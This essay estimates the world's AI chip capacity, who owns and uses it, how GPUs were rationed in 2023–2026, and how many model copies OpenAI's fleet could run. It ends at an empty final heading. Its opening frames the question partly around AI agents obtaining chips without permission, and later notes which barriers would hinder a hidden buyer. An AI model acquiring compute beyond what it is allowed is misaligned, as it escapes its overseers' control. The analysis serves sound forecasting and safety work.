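# How much of the world's AI computing capacity could one system use?

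## Who owns and who uses the world's AI chips

AI models run on specialised chips, and companies operate millions of them in data centres around the world. The companies use these chips to develop new models, to run finished models for customers, and for older kinds of work such as choosing which advertisements to show each person. The stock of chips limits how much AI can run at once. Each running copy of a model occupies part of a chip, so running ten times as many copies at once takes roughly ten times the capacity.

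The number of copies any one system can run therefore depends on the share of the world's chips it can hold. The system might be a single model, everything that one company runs, or a group of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) that has obtained chips without permission. There is a simple argument that this share will stay small. Chips are expensive, many firms want them, and the firms that have them use them for work that earns money. Anyone who wants a large share must outbid or displace these users.

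One reply is that a small share may be enough. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text two chip types from Nvidia's Blackwell generation could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable model with a trillion parameters. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates how many AI chips exist and who has them; most of the figures below are its work.) These two types made up about 40 per cent of world capacity at the end of 2025. With the very long inputs typical of agents' work, they could write about 500 million tokens a second. A token is the unit of text, usually part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. One per cent of that output would be enough for about 140,000 copies of the model, each writing 35 tokens a second. With short inputs, the same chips would produce forty times as many tokens.

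The other reply is that shares can grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a case in which two companies start with a fifth of world capacity, expand a third faster than the world as a whole, and double their joint share in two and a half years. The strength of the argument and the replies depends on how much capacity exists, who controls it, and how much of it the leading developers already use.

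### Measuring chips of different speeds

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models depend on. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) are the most common kind, but Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has the Trainium. A new accelerator may do several times the work of an old one, so researchers convert chip counts into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of deliveries, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format that AI developers now use widely and whose low precision makes it fast. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count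 as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or H100e.

The unit measures theoretical speed, and how well it indicates useful work depends on the kind of work. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running it over large amounts of data. Before and between big training runs, developers also run experiments, in which they try out methods and train models that they never release. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and is called serving when a company does it for customers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half its capacity in 2025 for inference and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of the research and development part went to experiments and other research, and a minority went to the final training runs.

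Inference speed often depends more on memory than on peak arithmetic. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips must read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators reduce this problem by running many copies together, so that all of them share each reading of the parameters. In Epoch AI's theoretical model of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, adding copies raises total output until about 870 are running, if each has 8,000 tokens of input. At 25,000 tokens of input, the limit falls to about 130. Copies therefore share chips, and the number of copies per chip varies widely with the length of the text each one handles.

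Newer chips have improved more in memory and in the links between chips than their peak speeds suggest. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the total capacity of the chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in a year for agents' inference, but only 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the Blackwell family supplied about 73 per cent of the world's estimated capacity for agents' inference by mid-2026, but only half of the peak arithmetic. The inference measure doesn't account for the maturity of the software, and in a check with one model, Kimi K3, a recent Blackwell chip delivered about half the predicted output. Still, a developer that runs mainly Blackwell chips probably has a larger share of the world's inference capacity than its share in H100e suggests.

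### Chips sold and chips operating

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold accelerators with a combined capacity of around 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The estimate is based mostly on the makers' reported revenue. Nvidia and its competitors record a sale when they deliver the hardware, possibly to a company that assembles servers. The chips then still have to be shipped to a data centre, installed and connected.

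There is little direct evidence on how long this takes. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips), said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut the time to weeks. Engineering problems can also cause delays. In early 2025, many buyers of one Blackwell system, the GB200, reportedly waited months to use it because the racks overheated.

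Because the stock of AI chips is growing so fast, even a short delay between sale and installation leaves a large share of it not yet running. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the total is only about 12 million. Both figures assume the same delay for every chip, which is surely wrong. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), two-thirds of all chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start running immediately. Applying a one-year delay to every chip would then give too low a total, because it would leave out the newest chips already running.

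Epoch's total is too high in that it includes chips that owners have retired, and too low in that it leaves out the smaller chip makers. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April 2026 correction to its ownership data that lowered the total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent. Estimates of this kind are accurate to perhaps one significant figure, and the choice between 16 and 12 million matters more than any of these errors.

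Makers had sold an estimated 31 million H100e by mid-2026, based on the 12 million sold by mid-2025 and 2.6-fold growth over the following year. Quarterly sales give the same total. Makers sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so two more quarters at that pace would also bring the total to about 31 million. The two calculations share most of their data, so their agreement confirms little beyond the arithmetic.

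Sales have kept rising since mid-2026. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together had capital expenditures of $230 billion in the same quarter, 118 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

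Because of this speed, the date of the total matters as much as what it counts. Dividing OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 by everything sold by mid-2026 would give less than 6 per cent, but that figure would be meaningless because OpenAI was also adding chips during those months. The best estimates of use are for the end of 2025, so all the shares below are of the fleet operating at that date.

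### The owners

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that was in TPUs. These are shares of chips sold; nobody has published a comparable breakdown of chips in operation.

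According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the estimate starts with Nvidia's periodic disclosures to investors of the share of its data-centre revenue that comes from its largest customers, which has stayed around half. Epoch divides that half among the five companies using financial analysts' estimates, checked against each company's capital spending. It then adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, assigning all of them to the company that designed them. Because of these additional chips, the five companies have more than two-thirds of the total, although they buy only about half of Nvidia's output.

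Chinese companies owned an estimated 5 per cent or slightly more of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American firms. This estimate leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, later counted capacity by where it arrived, and estimated that about 10 per cent of the capacity delivered since 2022 went to China and 72 per cent to the United States.

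Chip ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Companies that own chips also rent from one another. Meta has signed contracts with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out again to its own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a hyperscaler can rent out its chips, give them to its own AI laboratory, or use them for products such as search and advertising. Epoch does not say which of these uses takes the most chips.

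Independent developers get chips through contracts, often for several years, and their share depends on how much money they can commit in advance. Inside Google or Meta, an executive decides how to divide chips between the AI laboratory and the company's other businesses. Neither kind of developer has to compete for its chips every day, which protects large users from sudden rivals and makes it hard for a newcomer to get a large share quickly.

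### The users

In September 2026 Epoch published estimates of the computing capacity available to five leading developers at the end of 2025. Two of the five, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, are divisions of larger companies. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has acquired. The intervals in the table are Epoch's 90 per cent ranges. The shares are Epoch's central estimates divided by each of the two possible sizes of the operating fleet.

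| Developer | Capacity, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | 5% |
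| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% | 51% |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Epoch estimates OpenAI's chip count from the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which OpenAI has disclosed as 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100e, so the estimate depends on how many of OpenAI's chips are newer models. Epoch assumes that OpenAI bought chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them. A separate calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close enough to support the estimate based on power.

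The estimate for Anthropic starts from weaker evidence, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic, its competitor, had 1.4 gigawatts. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e by itself, which gives the estimate some support. The estimate for SpaceXAI is based on company statements about two sites near Memphis, and Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher figure of 635,000. The estimates for DeepMind and for Meta's laboratory are the least certain, because neither parent company publishes what share of its chips the laboratory receives. Epoch guesses about half in each case. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been the larger user.

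The 51 per cent in the last column is probably too high. DeepMind's and Meta's figures already allow for chips not yet installed, assuming a typical delay of about one quarter. A two-quarter delay would reduce the world's operating fleet to 12 million H100e, but it would also reduce Google's and Meta's fleets. Adjusting those two labs' figures using Epoch's own range for the delay lowers the five-lab total to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47 per cent. That fits Epoch's judgement in May that the five together probably used less than half of the world's capacity.

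In these estimates, "used" chips are those that are running and available to the developer, though some may stand idle for part of the day. It is also open to dispute which chips count as part of a developer's fleet. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls, and Epoch leaves these out. Counting them might add up to a quarter to OpenAI's total, which would raise its share of 16 million from 11 to nearly 14 per cent. Epoch does include the chips behind such arrangements for Anthropic, which pays for them. The chips at Microsoft should be counted in an estimate of how widely a model runs, but not in an estimate of how much computing capacity OpenAI could switch to another purpose.

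A single model has less computing capacity than its developer. With half of OpenAI's capacity devoted to research and development, about 870,000 H100e remained for serving users, shared among several models. This was about 5 per cent of an operating fleet of 16 million H100e.

### The rest of the fleet

Between half and three-fifths of the world's operating capacity was therefore used for something other than the five leading laboratories' work. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown, but it names the likely users. Recommender systems, which select posts and advertisements, are among the largest. At Meta and Google, many of these now have the same basic design as large language models, and they help earn the advertising revenue that funds much else. Google's cloud customers use another part. Other likely users are smaller developers of language models, including Chinese ones, and the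 many companies that run freely downloadable models for themselves or others. Models for images, video, sound, biology and robotics also need accelerators. Microsoft and Amazon have their own laboratories, but Epoch does not know their size.

This partly supports the argument from rival demand. On the central estimates, no developer had more than about a sixth of the operating fleet, and the other users had contracts or profitable businesses to defend. But some rivals are easier to displace than others. A developer that wants chips another cloud customer is using has to wait for a contract to end or pay for new capacity. Google DeepMind needs only a decision by Google's management to take chips from a recommender system, and management can weigh the loss in advertising against the gain elsewhere.

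Competition for the remainder was increasing in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand for tokens about tenfold, though it had only rough proxies for demand, such as the number of tokens Google reports processing. By May, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year.

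## How scarce GPUs were rationed in 2023 and 2024

The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, set off a rush for GPUs. By April 2023, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle were short of capacity for customers who wanted to build AI software, according to *Big cloud server shortage could slow generative AI's breakneck pace* (Bourne, 2023).

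In *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, the best contemporary account of the shortage, Pascal (2023) tried to estimate total demand by talking to executives at cloud companies and AI startups. The guesses were 50,000 H100s for OpenAI, perhaps 100,000 for Meta, 30,000 for each of the four big clouds and 100,000 for the smaller clouds together. With a few other developers, the total came to about 432,000 chips, worth about $15 billion. By comparison, Nvidia's whole data-centre business had taken in $4.28 billion in the quarter to April. The total counts some chips twice, once for the cloud that buys them and once for the startup that rents them, and it leaves out Chinese companies.

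Supply over the whole of 2023 was not far from demand. AIwire (2023) estimated that buyers would spend $16.5 billion on H100s that year at about $30,000 each, which implies 550,000 chips. Much of the shortage came from timing, because Nvidia expected substantially more supply in the second half of the year than in the first, and its customers wanted their chips immediately.

### Packaging and memory

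Nvidia designs the H100, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. TSMC could produce enough processors, but it couldn't keep up with demand for the next step, which mounts each processor beside several stacks of memory on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon whose wiring carries data between them. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that demand for CoWoS had tripled in a year and that the company could meet about 80 per cent of its customers' needs, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He expected the shortage to last another 18 months.

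TrendForce (2024) reported that J.P. Morgan traced the problem to the interposers, which need tiny vertical connections through the silicon. The precision machines for making these connections took a long time to arrive.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits next to the processor, was also hard to get. SK Hynix of South Korea made all or most of the HBM in the fastest version of the H100. Samsung and Micron had not yet managed to raise their output of the same generation, according to Pascal. One of Pascal's contacts estimated that an H100 took six months from the start of production to sale. If that is right, an extra batch started in the month after ChatGPT's release would not have reached customers until mid-2023.

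Unfilled orders accumulate, so a supplier that meets 80 per cent of its orders for a year ends the year with a queue worth three months of output. Buyers lengthened the queue by ordering chips before they needed them, for fear of going without later. At the peak they waited 8 to 11 months for an H100, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024). For complete GPU servers, the wait in late 2023 was up to 52 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*.

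### How Nvidia chose among buyers

Nvidia charged high prices for its chips, but not high enough to end the shortage, so it decided who got them. AIwire cites an estimate that an H100 cost $3,320 to make, about a ninth of its retail price. Nvidia didn't raise prices further because it had to keep its customers' trust. Robison (2024) pointed out in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply* that customers who suspected favouritism might order more than they needed or turn to Nvidia's rival AMD.

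Nvidia's executives explained how they allocated chips on a call with investors in February 2024, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. Colette Kress, the finance chief, stressed Nvidia's long relationships with customers who shared their building plans in advance. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said "We allocate fairly", and added that Nvidia avoided sending chips to data centres that were not ready for them. He also liked to bring cloud companies customers for the chips Nvidia supplied.

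Pascal describes a less neutral practice, in which Nvidia asked who would use the chips and preferred well-known brands and startups with strong founders. If Microsoft asked for 10,000 H100s for one such startup, it could receive them on top of its normal allocation. Buyers who committed more money in advance also got more chips. Nvidia seemed to favour cloud companies that were not designing competing chips, though Pascal calls this speculation. CoreWeave, in which Nvidia had invested, was the first cloud to offer H100s. By August 2023 its bookings came to between 35,000 and 40,000 H100s, while Google Cloud had about 25,000.

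The largest allocations still went to the largest companies. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft and Meta had each bought up to 150,000 H100s, and Google, Amazon, Oracle and the Chinese company Tencent 50,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware. Dell, Lenovo and HPE, which build servers for other businesses, could not get enough GPUs to fill their orders.

No single buyer came close to taking most of the supply. TrendForce forecast that Microsoft would account for 20.2 per cent of world demand for high-end AI servers in 2024, Google for 16.6, AWS for 16 and Meta for 10.8. These companies bought partly for their cloud customers, so the share any one developer could use was smaller still.

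### What the clouds asked of their customers

Most startups rented their GPUs, so cloud companies decided whether they got any. In August 2023, Microsoft's and Google's clouds were effectively full for new customers who wanted hundreds or thousands of H100s, and AWS was nearly full, according to Pascal's contacts. Microsoft had perhaps 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, and most of its capacity went to its partner, OpenAI. Bourne also noted that OpenAI had priority over other startups.

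Smaller clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda still had chips to offer, but they wanted long commitments. Startups building new models typically signed for three years and paid $10 million to $50 million for a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs. An order for 5,000 GPUs might arrive in stages, with 2,000 to 4,000 ready after four or five months and the rest after about six.

Prices differed widely between providers. One buyer told Pascal that Oracle had quoted close to $4 an hour for an A100, the H100's predecessor, nearly twice Google's quote for the same hardware and commitment. A startup with cash could therefore sometimes get GPUs by paying more at another provider when one cloud was full. A startup that could not commit $10 million, or could not predict its needs three years ahead, had few options.

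### Rationing inside Microsoft and Amazon

Even a company that owned a cloud could run short of chips for its own staff. In March 2023, Microsoft was already using GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, in Bing and was about to add it to its Office programs. Microsoft lacked the hardware for everything, so it limited how much teams working on other AI tools could use, according to The Information, which had spoken to three employees. It gave priority to the products with the most strategic value to the company. At least one cloud customer also reported a long wait to use OpenAI's software through Microsoft.

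Amazon's retail business was short of more than 1,000 servers with eight H100s each, or over 8,000 GPUs, throughout the second half of 2024, according to internal documents that Business Insider obtained and Data Center Dynamics summarised. An outside estimate from November 2024 put Amazon's total at the equivalent of 250,000 to 400,000 H100s, so the shortfall was equal to 2 or 3 per cent of the whole company's fleet. The retail business was spending $4.5 billion a year on AWS but still couldn't get all the GPUs it wanted, and some of its employees went months without any.

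In July 2024 Amazon introduced a system called Project Greenland to ration GPUs. Teams had to show that a project was approved and ready to start, and say when it would bring a financial return. Amazon then ranked the requests, partly by the expected benefit per GPU. It could also take GPUs back from a running project if a more valuable one needed them. An Amazon spokesperson later said that the shortage was over and that the retail business had ample capacity.

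### Limits for chatbot users, and a public pool

OpenAI had too few GPUs even with its priority at Microsoft, and it passed part of the shortage on to its users. When it brought GPT-4 to ChatGPT's paying subscribers in March 2023, it announced a cap that would vary with demand, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Subscribers could at first send 100 messages every four hours. OpenAI soon cut this to 50, and then to 25 every three hours, according to SlashGear's *ChatGPT Servers Go Down Again, New User Signups Suspended*, so the hourly allowance fell by two-thirds overall.

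In July, OpenAI said it was doubling the limit to 40 messages every three hours. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Increases GPT-4 Message Cap To 50 For ChatGPT Plus Users* put the new limit at 50, which would be exactly double the previous 25. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4*, apparently by an employee, also gives 40 and calls the caps "mainly a factor of compute scarcity".

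Offering to pay more did not help individual subscribers much. In another thread, *Less than 40 requests for paid service is not acceptable. GPT-4*, one user offered $100 a month for a service without a cap. OpenAI reserved unlimited GPT-4 for business customers and began selling them an Enterprise plan in August. Free users had no access to GPT-4. In November, after new features caused another surge in demand, OpenAI stopped accepting new paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023).

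University researchers are at a disadvantage in a market of three-year contracts, but a government can reserve some chips for them, as India's has done on a large scale. By October 2026 its IndiaAI Mission had assembled more than 38,000 GPUs that researchers and startups could rent at subsidised rates, according to *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026). If each were as fast as an H100, they would make up about a quarter of 1 per cent of the 16 million H100e that may have been running worldwide at the end of 2025.

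The pool doesn't suit everyone who qualifies. CynLr, a robotics company, needs its computers wired directly to its robots because a delayed signal could make a robotic arm hit a wall. Armory, a defence company, cannot use shared servers for security reasons.

### Why the waits became shorter

By February 2024, the wait for an H100 had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months. The main cause was probably that TSMC had expanded its packaging lines. TSMC planned to double its mid-2023 capacity by the end of 2024, and Tom's Hardware took the shorter waits as a sign that it was ahead of schedule. Some companies that had bought large numbers of H100s began to resell them, since the chips were expensive to maintain and had become easier to replace. AWS introduced shorter rentals. Later in the year, the wait fell to 8–12 weeks, according to a Dell manager in Taiwan cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's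 H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*.

TrendForce noted in February that demand still exceeded supply and that H100 prices had not dropped much. In September 2024, Nvidia's customers still regarded every chip they received as an advantage over competitors who had gone without, according to Fortune (2024). Late that year, Kress said that supplies of both the H100's generation and its successor, Blackwell, remained limited, and that demand for Blackwell would exceed supply for several more quarters, as CRN's *Nvidia* reported. Amazon's retail business was short of H100s during these same months, when an outside buyer could supposedly get one in a few weeks. Delivery times measure how long a buyer with money has to wait, so they are a poor guide to whether a team can get chips that its own company would rather use elsewhere.

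### The delays of 2026

Indian startups reported waits of three to four months for GPUs in October 2026. Waits of that length had been an improvement in February 2024, but they still hurt small companies. An investor told Kawale and Srivastav that a whole engineering team could lose three months. Juspay, a payments company that pays for GPUs out of its own cash flow, had supplier commitments of three to six months and said it would have spent more if it could. Another investor said three-year commitments improved a buyer's chances of getting GPUs, but startups found it hard to forecast their demand.

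The wait for some of Nvidia's newest chips was almost as long as at the peak in 2023. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from Taiwan's *Commercial Times* for the B300, a late Blackwell chip, and the GB300, which combines a GPU with a general-purpose processor. The table compares these waits with the earlier delays.

| Date | Hardware | Reported wait | Source |
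|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, 2023 | H100 | 8–11 months | TrendForce |
| Late 2023 | GPU servers | up to 52 weeks | Tom's Hardware |
| February 2024 | H100 | 3–4 months | TrendForce |
| Later in 2024 | H100 | 8–12 weeks | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | GPUs for Indian startups | 3–4 months | Kawale and Srivastav |
| November 2026 | B300 | 26–40 weeks | Faisal |
| November 2026 | GB300 | 14–26 weeks | Faisal |

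These waits are for different products and kinds of buyer, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Buyers still had to queue even though chip makers sold about 19 million H100e in the year to mid-2026, more than thirty times the estimated H100 output of 2023.

Memory had become the main bottleneck. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale, and by the end of 2025 SK Hynix and Micron had already sold everything they would produce in 2026. Micron's chief executive expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Power and data-centre space were also scarce. Juspay's chief operating officer said the largest cloud companies had already reserved most of both outside India.

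The delays of November 2026 applied to new orders. Nvidia's partners were still delivering earlier ones as normal, according to eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*. A company that had ordered a year earlier could keep expanding while a new buyer waited until mid-2027.

### Could a newcomer still get a large share?

Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of the young chatbot developer Inflection, told Pascal that the company would have 22,000 H100s in operation by December 2023. That was 4 per cent of the year's estimated output, about the same as SpaceXAI's share of the world's operating chips two years later. At the server prices that Pascal collected, the hardware was worth around $1 billion. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion, and Nvidia was one of its investors. CoreWeave, which Nvidia had also backed, booked more H100s than Google's cloud had. The shortage may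 have helped these newcomers, because it let Nvidia choose its customers.

A newcomer without such a backer faced questions from Nvidia about the end user, demands from cloud providers for commitments of several years, and waits of months between ordering chips and receiving them. These barriers would have seriously hindered anyone who wanted a large share quickly or had to hide their identity, but they depended on the shortage. Once owners were reselling H100s and AWS was renting out GPUs for short periods, a buyer could get some chips without Nvidia's approval or a long contract.

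The shortage was much less of a barrier to a model that a large company already wanted to use. In March 2023, Microsoft found capacity for GPT-4 by restricting its other teams' access to GPUs. Those teams could not outbid the Bing and Office groups or appeal to a contract. A company can reallocate only the chips it already has.

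## How many AI copies OpenAI's fleet could run

OpenAI used more computing capacity at the end of 2025 than any other independent developer, and it is the only leading laboratory that has disclosed the size of its fleet over several years. That makes it the best case for estimating how many copies of its models one company could run.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the chips OpenAI was already using to run its models could do the work of about 7 million people, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the models were able to do. Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models wrote in a day, and then how many tokens correspond to one person's day of work.

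### From chips to tokens

Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e, with a likely range of 800,000 to 1.4 million. OpenAI used about 44 per cent of this capacity, or 480,000 H100e, to run models for users and the rest for training and experiments. Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, which are based on electrical power rather than press reports, support the total. They are 386,000 H100e for the end of 2024 and 1.74 million for the end of 2025. If the fleet grew steadily between those dates, it passed 1.1 million in September 2025.

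At their full rated speed, 480,000 H100s would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations a day. Chips that serve users do much less, partly because they wait for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed that they ran at only 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed. It also assumed that the newest chips used 4-bit numbers, which they process faster than 8-bit ones. It estimated a total of around 10²⁵ operations a day.

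Writing one token takes roughly two operations for every active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. (Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time.) The researchers had to guess the size of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, and assumed 50 to 300 billion active parameters, or 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Dividing 10²⁵ operations a day by these numbers gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The published range is 10 to 100 trillion.

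They also used ChatGPT traffic to estimate the number of tokens. Users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, so the number had probably reached 4 billion by September. If each message involved 4,000 tokens, and companies that build OpenAI's models into their own software added another 25%, GPT-5 generated about 20 trillion tokens a day. This is only a rough check because both of those figures are assumptions. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

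Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. The Epoch researchers round this to 35 trillion and take it as a sign that their own figure is about right. But the tokens processed may include input as well as output, in which case Google's models generated considerably fewer.

### From tokens to workers

People think at around 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day, that is 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers, but only if GPT-5 achieves as much per token as a person does by thinking. That depends on the task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a translator's thoughts.

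In programming, GPT-5 needs many more tokens than a person does. The organisation METR tests how long a software task AI models can complete on their own, measuring each task by the time skilled people take. Finding the fault in a program, for example, might take a programmer an hour. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a one-hour task, whereas a person thinks only about 30,000 tokens' worth in that time. An eight-hour working day would therefore take GPT-5 between 0.8 and 8 million tokens. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day could do the work of between 2.4 and 24 million people.

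Epoch AI combined the two approaches because nobody knows how many human tokens equal one GPT-5 token. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers, which implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per working day. That is near the middle of the range based on METR's tasks and eleven times the figure based on human thinking speed.

The top of the 90 per cent interval is 750 times the bottom. The largest source of this uncertainty is the number of tokens in a working day, which varies by a factor of more than 30. The number of operations per token and the assumed efficiency of the chips each vary by a factor of six. The size of OpenAI's fleet adds very little uncertainty, because its high estimate is less than twice the low one.

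A copy that writes 35 tokens a second without stopping produces about 3 million tokens a day, slightly more than the 2.7 million in a worker's day. Seven million workers are therefore equal to roughly 6 million copies running all the time. If copies wrote twice as fast, half as many would do the same work.

The word "worker" also refers only to the amount of work a person would do in a day on tasks the model can already complete, which is much less than a human job covers. If GPT-5 can debug a program but cannot run the project it belongs to, its copies count as workers only for the debugging. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees in 2025, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 could not do with any amount of computing.

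Seven million copies would be more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, but the world's working population is hundreds of times larger. The copies would matter more in a narrow field such as AI research. The leading AI laboratories together employ around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. If OpenAI used its copies only for AI research, there would be about 700 for each of those employees. They would speed up the research only to the extent that it consists of tasks they can do.

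### The comparison with the brain

Some earlier estimates come from dividing the available computing capacity by the capacity of a human brain. The brain's capacity is uncertain, but a common figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second. OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day come to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, enough for roughly 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the correct ratio is about 70.

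Part of the real gap arises because the brain method assumes a brain runs 24 hours a day, whereas a digital worker supplies only eight hours of work. If each brain also needs only eight hours of computing a day, the same chips could run about 350,000 brains, and 7 million is still 20 times that number.

The rest of the gap comes from assuming that a machine needs as much arithmetic as a brain to do the same work. On Epoch's median estimate, a digital worker uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations for a day's work, a twentieth of what a brain would perform in eight hours. For tasks a model can already do, measuring the operations it uses is better than guessing from the brain. The brain method made more sense when no model could do the tasks, so there was nothing to measure.

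Before 2025, forecasters also often assumed that a developer would run a finished model on the chips that had trained it. For GPT-4, this gave an estimate of about 300,000 copies, each writing ten words a second. The method is now mainly of historical interest because leading developers have far more chips than they use for any one training run.

### Using the whole fleet

The estimate of 7 million covers only the 44 per cent of OpenAI's capacity that ran models for users. If OpenAI had stopped all training and experiments and used every chip to run models, it would have had enough capacity for 16 million workers. Its fleet then grew by more than half in the last months of 2025.

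The table applies the same assumptions to different numbers of chips. The shares are of the world's operating fleet at each date, assuming that chips take three months to install.

| Chips running models | Capacity (H100e) | Share of the world's operating fleet | Tokens a day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inference chips, September 2025 | 480,000 | 4% | 19 trillion | 7 million |
| OpenAI's whole fleet, September 2025 | 1.1 million | 9% | 43 trillion | 16 million |
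| OpenAI's whole fleet, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 11% | 69 trillion | 25 million |
| One per cent of the world's fleet, end of 2025 | 160,000 | 1% | 6 trillion | 2.3 million |

All four rows use the same rate, about 460 tokens a second per H100e. This is 19 trillion tokens divided by 480,000 H100e and by the 86,400 seconds in a day. It is an average over the whole day, including the hours when few people use ChatGPT.

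A rate of 460 tokens a second per H100e is plausible for a service that mostly answers short messages. It falls between two estimates from Epoch's theoretical model of Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, which are about 2,500 with short inputs and about 60 with the very long inputs typical of agents. The comparison is loose because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 are different models.

This suggests that 7 million may be too high for long tasks. The figure combines the output of a fleet that mainly served a chatbot with the number of tokens an agent needs for hours of programming. At the long-input rate of 60 tokens a second per H100e, OpenAI's inference chips could have supported only about 1 million workers. Epoch AI acknowledges that long inputs would make the chips less efficient, and its interval includes this result.

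### What newer models would change

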